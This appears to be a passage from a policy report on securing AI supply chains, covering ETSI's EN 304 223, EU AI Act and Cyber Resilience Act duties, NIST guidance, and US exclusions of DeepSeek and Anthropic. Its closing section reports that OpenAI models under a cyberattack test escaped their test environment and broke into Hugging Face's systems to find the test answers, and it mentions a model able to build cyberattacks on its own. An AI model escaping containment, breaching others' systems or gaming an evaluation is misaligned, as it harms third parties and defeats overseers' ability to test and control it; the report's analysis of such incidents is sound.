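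The 72 provisions repeat those of the British code almost word for word. ETSI added notes on how its roles correspond to those in the EU AI Act, included ongoing maintenance in the system operator's role, and removed a reference to "UK consumers". SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) describes the text as "extensively reviewed", but some odd mistakes remain. The standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", presumably meaning that AI affects them indirectly. A provision on cleaning data refers readers to another clause for rules on open source, which that clause doesn't mention.

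The speed and the light editing suggest that a government with a finished draft can greatly influence what ETSI adopts. The British consultation was the main chance for outsiders to change the substance, even though the result is a European standard. National approval still matters because it gives a buyer in Estonia or Spain a text that the national standards body has published.

When the EU requests a standard, ETSI uses a separate procedure in which only bodies from the European Economic Area vote. EN 304 223 did not go through that procedure, so it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

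### Testing and adoption

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, an American non-profit, held a workshop on the British code with participants from government, industry and universities. Its summary does not name or count them. They discussed the importance of aligning the code with ETSI's work and the US AI Risk Management Framework to avoid duplicated effort. The Center praised the code as a meaningful step and noted that it covers a system from the first decision to build it to its disposal.

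Participants complained of "consultation fatigue" because they had so many standards projects to comment on at once. They wanted more time and a clearer account of how their feedback would be used. They also doubted that organisations could implement the code, since many that already used AI knew little about its particular security risks or lacked the skills to assess them. A shorter list of requirements might help those organisations more than more consultation would.

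A buyer also needs a way to check whether a supplier meets the standard. Anyone can see whether a developer has published hashes and a disclosure policy, but two assessors could easily disagree about provisions that call for "proportionate" protections or "accessible" explanations. ETSI planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that this specification was still in development. That month ETSI (2026) released TS 104 008, a general method for checking AI systems continuously as they change. It could support such assessments but does not set a test for each provision of EN 304 223. Some respondents to the British consultation had asked for a certification scheme, and the government said only that it was talking to the certification industry.

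National bodies have begun to adopt the standard. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025. National adoption is little evidence that companies use the standard, because national bodies have to publish every European standard that ETSI adopts. There seems to be no public count of the companies that follow it. Without an agreed test, a count would have to rely on companies' own claims.

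ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards that partly overlap with ETSI's. ETSI uses ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and terms, to match its principles to the stages of a system's life. It also refers to ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security in general. Another ISO/IEC project, 27090, gives guidance on threats to AI systems but sets no requirements. Auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, so the hospital could ask its software firm for a certificate. The certificate would show that the firm manages security systematically, but not that it had recorded its training data or re-tested the model it downloaded. The hospital could cite EN 304 223 in the contract to cover those duties, but would have to ask for the records and test results itself.

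## The EU AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the standards behind them

EN 304 223 protects the hospital only if its supplier agrees to follow it. The European Union also has two binding laws that cover the security of AI components. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, governs AI systems and models. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), in force since December 2024, governs most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Both set broad duties and leave much of the technical detail to standards. The standards for the AI Act came late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that depended on them.

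### High-risk systems and their suppliers

The AI Act places its main security duty on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants. Others are part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. If the invented hospital is in the EU, a chatbot that suggests doses to its individual patients would probably be high-risk, but one that only repeats the official leaflet might not be.

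*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit vulnerabilities and change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against data poisoning and against tampering with the pre-trained components used in training. A software firm that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded open-weight model therefore has to consider whether somebody planted a backdoor in the model. But the article requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". No scan can rule out a backdoor, so the firm cannot easily tell how much testing is enough.

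The firm also needs information from the people who made the model. Under *Article 25* of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This is firmer than ETSI's standard, which only advises developers to hand over their documentation. The two sides still negotiate the details, and a small firm may get little from a large model developer. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

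A buyer can become a provider without meaning to. The hospital would take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on a high-risk chatbot, or if it bought a general chatbot and changed its purpose to recommending doses. The original provider would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. But the original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general chatbots therefore have a reason to include that statement in their standard terms.

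The current wording of these rules comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It specifies what the original provider must provide and lists AI models among the supplies that need a written agreement. It also lets authorities fine companies that break either rule. The Act's fines for such breaches go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

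### Components and vulnerability reports under the CRA

The CRA mainly binds manufacturers, the companies that develop a product and market it under their own name. They must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including open-source ones, so that these do not compromise the product. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

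Manufacturers also have to produce an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. It need only cover the product's top-level dependencies, whereas under CISA's July 2026 list it should cover every component. Manufacturers must show the SBOM to authorities on request but do not have to give it to customers, so buyers who want a copy need a contract that entitles them to one.

The reporting duty took effect first, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. Companies had previously shared such information mostly by choice, according to *Get Ready*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a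 vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the fuller notification.

The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national incident response team through a single website that ENISA runs. The team normally passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries, but it can hold a report back in exceptional circumstances. In December 2025, the European Commission adopted rules on when security grounds justify this. A delay may be sensible because a report can describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet.

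The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, came soon after the reporting duty began. The CRA covers incidents like malicious code in an official release, so the company probably had to report the attack if it markets LiteLLM commercially in the EU. A warning within a day would have been too late for people who had already downloaded the malicious version, but it could still have prompted them to change their passwords and keys.

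The CRA applies less clearly to models than to libraries. It defines software as computer code, so lawyers could argue over whether a file of weights is a product on its own. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it does not apply to the hospital's chatbot if the chatbot is a medical device. It may still apply to the commercial software that the firm used to build the chatbot.

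### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Duty | Law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the most capable general-purpose models | AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | CRA | Applies to manufacturers since 11 September 2026 |
| Check components, draw up an SBOM and meet the other product rules | CRA | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
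| Secure high-risk systems with listed uses, and make agreements with their suppliers | AI Act, Articles 15 and 25 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Do the same for high-risk systems in regulated products | AI Act, Articles 15 and 25 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties it postponed would have started. Its preamble attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance and to the slow appointment of national authorities. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what was required, and the European Union expected this to raise their costs considerably. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

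A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives providers some reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, although AI products change so often that few may benefit for long.

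The amendment also repeats that a high-risk system that meets the CRA's essential security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration covers that part. A company that sells hiring software could therefore do much of the work for both laws only once. The medical chatbot could not use this route, because the CRA excludes it.

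### How a harmonised standard works

A standard can answer the software firm's question about how much testing is enough. It gains legal weight in five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the three European standards bodies, for a standard that covers certain duties in a law.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. In CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies send the experts.
3. The national bodies consult people in their countries, comment on the draft and vote on it. This stage is called the enquiry.
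4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fifth step, authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal duties the standard covers. They can still challenge the company if they have evidence. A company may instead prove its compliance in another way, but this usually costs more and leaves it less certain of the result.

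In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce a set of standards under the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. A joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work. DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), an entry in the project list of Germany's national standards body, dates the start of the cybersecurity project to 2 October 2024, seven months before the original deadline.

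JTC 21 finished its draft standard, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), in May 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July. The result does not seem to be public yet, and following the standard does not yet give anyone a presumption of compliance.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure to save time by skipping the formal vote when the enquiry result is positive. The committee leaves the comments for the next version. This could save months, but the first version may contain faults that national experts have already pointed out, and companies that follow it will still have legal protection. It is unclear whether the cybersecurity standard will take the shorter route, because the CEN project page still lists a formal vote as the next stage after the enquiry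 closes.

According to DIN (2026), the draft offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal, an agreed test that EN 304 223 lacks. But the draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It would help the software firm with a poisoned model, but probably much less with a stolen publishing key like the one in the LiteLLM attack. The firm would need a second standard for that, or another way to show that it meets Article 15.

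### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Until a harmonised standard exists, these developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

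The AI Office organised the drafting of that code. A consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and in September 2024 an opening online meeting attracted nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the subjects of the four working groups that followed:

- transparency and copyright;
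- identifying and assessing systemic risk;
- technical measures against systemic risk;
- governance measures against systemic risk.

Participants commented on successive drafts but did not vote on the text. Thirteen independent experts, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the groups and decided what to write. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts, and representatives of EU governments took part. The AI Office published the code on 10 July 2025. *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) gives the planned date as 2 May, so the code was ten weeks late, a much shorter delay than that of the cybersecurity standard.

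The general-purpose AI code of practice was produced quickly, but the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* nevertheless calls the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies.

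### What the code asks for model weights

The code's safety and security chapter calls for each developer to set a security goal that specifies the kinds of attackers it intends to keep out. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers must keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, stop people from copying the weights to unmanaged devices, and protect them in storage and in transit. They must also restrict data centre access to staff who need it and inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices. The summary also lists measures against insider threats, including background checks.

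A developer can replace a listed measure with another if it explains how the alternative achieves the same purpose. It must report its goal and measures to the AI Office before releasing the model. According to the European Commission (2025), the report must also describe how far the measures follow international standards or other guidance, such as a study by the think tank RAND on securing model weights. It must include any available report from an outside security review. Developers must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions. Small companies may give less detail.

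The AI Office receives all this without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so it can check how well a developer protects its weights. The hospital has to trust that someone has made this check, because the code does not entitle customers to the full report.

The weight-protection commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download, and it ends once a developer publishes a model's weights. The exemption makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief gains little from a model that is weaker than a free one, but it makes less sense for protecting customers, since an intruder who can reach the weights might change them as well as copy them. Article 55 still applies to an exempt model if it poses systemic risk, but the developer has to work out what "adequate" means without the code's list.

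### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others do not make models powerful enough for the safety and security chapter to apply to them. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, says in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code creates legal uncertainty and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta is still bound by Article 55, but it must prove to the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, have not signed either. Even if these companies signed,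 the security measures would have limited effect on the models they publish, since the commitment ends on release.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested soon after publication that the chapter could shape what people expect of leading AI developers worldwide. The list of signatories gives this some support, because most of the leading American developers have accepted the same security text though no American law required them to.

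### Corporate weight in the committees

Critics say large companies have too much influence over the standards that define their own legal duties. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that employees of companies and consultancies made up more than half of JTC 21. Few universities or charities can pay staff to attend years of meetings.

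A headcount does not prove that companies control the result. Countries hold the votes in CEN and CENELEC, whereas in ETSI the largest companies have far more voting weight than a university. But the committee has settled most of the text before a vote takes place, and the vote helps outsiders only if they take part in the national consultation. Lithuania's standards body shows zero comments on its page for the cybersecurity draft. People may have sent comments another way, but the figure gives little sign that many outsiders took part.

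The usual reply is that the companies have the expertise. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes this argument about the code. It objects that developers of general-purpose models were only about 4% of the participants, although the Act gives them a larger role than other groups. It also warns against giving all views equal weight when some are "not grounded in technical realities". If there were 1,000 participants, about 40 were model developers. They had their own workshops, however, so the percentage probably understates their influence.

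The reply is persuasive about drafting. The SPDX group, for example, made its list workable only after practitioners objected to the early drafts. It is less persuasive about how strict a rule should be, because suppliers that know what is feasible also know which rules would be expensive and may oppose them. The code's arrangement handles this better than a standards committee does, since developers could explain the technical problems while independent experts wrote the text. Even so, no study seems to have compared successive drafts of the code or the standard to see whose comments changed the security requirements.

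### How the two laws treat open-source maintainers

Both laws are meant to spare people who give software away. The AI Act's rule on written agreements does not apply to tools, services and components published under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages their makers to publish model cards and data sheets. The maintainer of a free training library therefore has no obligations to the software firm under Article 25, even if the firm's chatbot is high-risk.

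The exception does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule requires the developer of an open-weight model to have a written agreement with every company that builds the model into a high-risk system. It might require the same of a volunteer who uploaded a compressed copy. Both would probably struggle to negotiate with thousands of strangers who download a file, so a licence that answers the main questions in advance may be the practical solution.

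Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists three more exemptions, which cover many open-source AI systems and relieve open-source model developers of some paperwork. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the exclusion "largely formal" because developers of open general-purpose models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The summary is useful for security because it may show the hospital which large public datasets went into its model, although it will not identify a poisoned file.

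The CRA does not cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so unpaid maintainers mostly have no duties under it. Hosting files on an open repository does not by itself make the host a supplier, which should protect PyPI and perhaps model hubs. A company that makes money from its open-source product counts as a manufacturer like any other.

The CRA creates the role of open-source steward for organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software that companies use in their products. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but authorities cannot fine them. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that stewards must also report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. This duty seems to start later for stewards than for manufacturers.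 ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says that stewards will use the reporting website "once applicable", and the CRA's article on stewards takes effect only in December 2027.

The CRA will affect open-source maintainers even where it does not bind them. From December 2027, every manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer. Thousands of products may contain the same component, so one maintainer may receive reports from many manufacturers. Some reports will include a finished fix, but the CRA does not require manufacturers to pay maintainers for the time they spend reading the others.

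## US federal guidance, purchasing rules and the dispute over Chinese models

Unlike the EU, which has the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the United States has no general law on the security of AI components. The federal government relies mainly on voluntary guidance and conditions on its own purchases. In January 2026 it withdrew its main condition on how suppliers develop their software. Later that year it excluded the Chinese company DeepSeek from civilian agencies and the American company Anthropic from the Defense Department's systems. Neither exclusion was based mainly on a tested flaw in the company's models.

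### NIST's framework and its AI profile

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218) lists practices for organisations that produce software. Version 1.1, from February 2022, sorts them into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting code and releases from tampering, producing software with few flaws, and responding to flaws found after release. It describes results and leaves the choice of tools to the developer. One of its tasks is to separate and protect each environment used to develop software, a standard that LiteLLM's shared build environment would not have met.

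SP 800-218A, a July 2024 supplement, adapts the framework to generative AI. It recommends that developers protect model weights and training data, check data for signs of poisoning before training on it, and track where data and models came from. NIST wrote it for companies that train models, companies that build systems on them, and buyers. The invented hospital could use it as a list of questions for its software firm.

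NIST does not certify anyone against either document. A June 2025 executive order required NIST to update the framework and set up a consortium with industry to help show companies how to apply it.

### Security controls for AI, still in draft

Federal agencies must protect their systems with controls from another NIST document, SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy measures. NIST is now writing "overlays" for AI, each listing the controls that matter for one kind of system, with guidance on how to apply them. The overlays may have more effect than the framework, because agencies and many of their contractors already use the catalogue.

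NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifies things;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- security controls for AI developers.

None of the overlays is final. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. The project page, which NIST updated in October, lists no later draft. The hospital's chatbot falls under the first overlay, so for now the hospital has only a general description of what that overlay will cover.

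An executive order of September 2026 required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project accordingly. Older documents keep their titles, so a buyer looking for these texts needs to search under both names.

NIST gathers comments through workshops, email and an open Slack group, where anyone can discuss the work with the NIST staff who lead it. An unpaid maintainer can therefore take part without becoming a member, unlike at ETSI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* traces the idea for the overlays to feedback at a workshop. For the January outline, NIST (2026) asked whether it had chosen the right use cases, structure and level of detail, and which further controls to add. But contributors have no vote, and NIST decides what to keep.

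### The attestation form and its withdrawal

For a few years the government made part of NIST's framework a condition of sale. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, the policy was a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and other attacks that people blamed on suppliers' insecure development practices. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies run, told agencies in memorandum M-22-18 to get a signed statement from software producers before using certain products. CISA wrote a common form for the statement, on which companies declared, among other things, that they separated their development environments, used multi-factor authentication, recorded where their components came from and checked for vulnerabilities.

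OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Russell Vought (2026), justified the decision by saying that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, had diverted agencies from working out their own requirements, and had ignored insecure hardware.

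Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking it. They may continue to use the form, and they may add a contract clause requiring the supplier to provide a current SBOM on request. Vought tells agencies that choose this clause for a cloud service to ask for an SBOM of the running environment.

The first reason is fair. The form recorded a supplier's own word, and a company could sign it and relax its practices a week later, as LiteLLM's staff relaxed their release approvals. The form would also have done little against the LiteLLM attack, which came two months after the withdrawal, because the policy did not require a statement for open-source software that an agency downloaded for free.

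The other two reasons are weaker. The form's neglect of hardware is a reason to add a hardware requirement, and agencies could always ask for more than the form did. The memorandum also cites no evaluation of the form, so the claim that it was unproven applies equally to whatever each agency writes in its place. A small supplier that sells to ten agencies may now have to complete ten questionnaires. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the old requirement also caused some uncertainty. But all suppliers were then working from the same text. Because a false statement to the government carries legal risk, companies also had some reason to check before they signed the form.

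Some common conditions may return through other routes, such as purchasing rules. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, has drafted a rule for purchases of large language models. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that contractors preferred the July draft to the earlier version but wanted more changes. Contractors had until 3 August to comment.

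Congress has gone further for defence. Its defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI that contractors supply, including measures against data poisoning and tampering, and to add it to procurement rules. The framework is supposed to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which outside assessors check how some defence suppliers protect sensitive information. If the Pentagon follows that model, defence suppliers will have to prove they follow security practices that civilian agencies now might not ask about.

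### The order against DeepSeek

The government can also exclude a supplier by name. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 set up a council that reviews suppliers and recommends exclusions. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for its own agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

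DHS used this power against DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it made public on 20 October. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, quotes the official notice at length in *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to ask CISA for an exception. If the 60 days ran from July, the deadline passed before suppliers that had built DeepSeek into their products could read the order in public.

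Most of the reasons DHS gives concern DeepSeek's own hosted service. Its servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure, and whatever a federal employee types may end up there. These reasons do not apply to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines. The only part of the order that covers that use is a brief remark that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Bot Mutiny mentions only one piece of security research on this point, and it is about DeepSeek's iPhone app.

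A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "overstretching the concept of national security". Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want measures that reach beyond the government's own systems. On 20 November 2026 they released the findings of a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). It found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems. It also found that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

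The report has three case studies. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an agency story, gives the details for two of them:

| Company | What it told the committees |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US; one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
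| DoorDash | Evaluated or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers; deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run; would need about six months to replace one that is embedded in a larger system |

The third company is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common the models are. The parts of the report reviewed in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) contain no accusation that any of the three companies broke a law.

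Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment American carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash's hardest case would take months rather than years to replace and would require no work on physical equipment. The chairs argue more convincingly that models are harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

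Some of their other evidence concerns a different danger, that attackers will use the models. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release. That is a serious problem, but barring DoorDash from using the model would not keep it from attackers, who can download it too.

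The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- an initiative to build American open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where models come from;
- an AI bill of materials;
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models;
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

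The second and third would help any buyer, regardless of its views on China. The bar would also depend on them, since a contractor cannot exclude a Chinese model it does not know it has.

The administration is discussing a milder measure. Three people told Reuters that officials had considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The aim would be to discourage use of the models without a ban, which might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

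Chinese state media reject the inquiry. In August the Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is hard to dispute, since the committees found that companies choose Chinese models partly because they are cheap.

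### Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used the 2018 law against an American developer, Anthropic, in a dispute over contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the appeal court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

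The determination had two legal bases, which went to different courts:

| Legal basis | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal district court, Northern California | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 law | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit | A panel upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on 25 September |

Lin found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the appeal ruling, explains how the panel reached the opposite result. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt or deny its operation. Anthropic argued that this covers only hostile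 actors. The majority held that "manipulate" and "deny" require no bad motive, so the test is Anthropic's conduct. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

The department's concern is legitimate, because a military that builds a model into its systems depends on the supplier's continued cooperation, which no test of the model can measure. But Anthropic had put its restrictions in the contract, where the department could read them and decide to buy elsewhere. Henderson objected that a contractor now counts as a risk if it is able and willing to enforce a term the department considers unreasonable. If so, other buyers can learn very little from the label about whether a product is secure.

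Anthropic asked the full appeal court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

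### Judging the supplier or the component

| Measure | What it depends on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation form | The supplier's practices, on its own word | Optional for each agency |
| DeepSeek order | Who the developer is and where it is based | In force for civilian agencies |
| Anthropic designation | The supplier's contract terms | Upheld on one legal basis, rejected on the other |
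| House chairs' proposed bar | The country where the model comes from | Recommendation only |
| NIST's overlays | The controls around a system | Early drafts |

The case for judging a model by its supplier is strongest where testing falls short. Tests cannot rule out a backdoor, and the committees warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A test also covers only the version tested, while the supplier can later send an update, change the licence or receive an order from its government. A list of excluded suppliers is also easy to apply, even for a hospital with no laboratory.

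However, the worst failures in AI supply chains so far have come through suppliers that nobody would have put on a restricted list. A rule based on nationality would have allowed both LiteLLM and the scanner that exposed it to attack. Rules about components apply to every supplier, and suppliers can take steps to meet them. Alibaba cannot change its nationality, but it can publish hashes, sign its files and document its data.

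The supplier's identity matters a great deal with a hosted service, because the supplier sees every question and can change the model at any time. It probably matters less when a company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, because the supplier can then do neither. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk to user data. A hidden backdoor remains possible, but it would do limited harm in a model that summarises support calls and much more in one that writes code for other companies' products. A ban on using the models for sensitive functions is therefore easier to defend than a ban covering all federal contract work, which would apply the same rule to a contractor's inventory tool as to the controls of a power grid.

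### What China's own standards ask

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public there. Providers must assess a source before they collect training data from it, reject it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, and keep records of where their data came from. The standard is nominally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare the security assessment they need before launching a public service.

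The requirement to record sources resembles the one in ETSI's standard, but its purpose differs. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and much of the text is about keeping a model from producing forbidden content, including political content, rather than stopping an attacker. A 2024 forerunner, TC260-003, also restricted the choice of supplier. A provider building its service on another company's model could use only one registered with the Chinese authorities, which in practice favoured Chinese models.

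Chinese developers and Western regulators do not seem to have a body in which they work together specifically on the security of AI supply chains. The closest equivalent is the joint ISO and IEC committee work on AI and on information security, in which the national standards bodies of China, the United States and European countries take part and companies supply many of the experts. Regulators can take part only through their national delegations. China did not sign the G7 list, the general SBOM text of July 2026 or the eight agencies' guidance of March. Western agencies are thus writing rules for components that include Qwen, one of the most widely used families of open-weight models, with no regular way to ask its developer which of the required records it could supply.

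## The Hugging Face intrusion and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by models that OpenAI was testing, four months before the House committees reported on Chinese models. Within two weeks of the news, NVIDIA cited the case when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that wants defenders to have open models and tools. Several other groups were already writing norms for AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions by using other software.

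### The intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to the police. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

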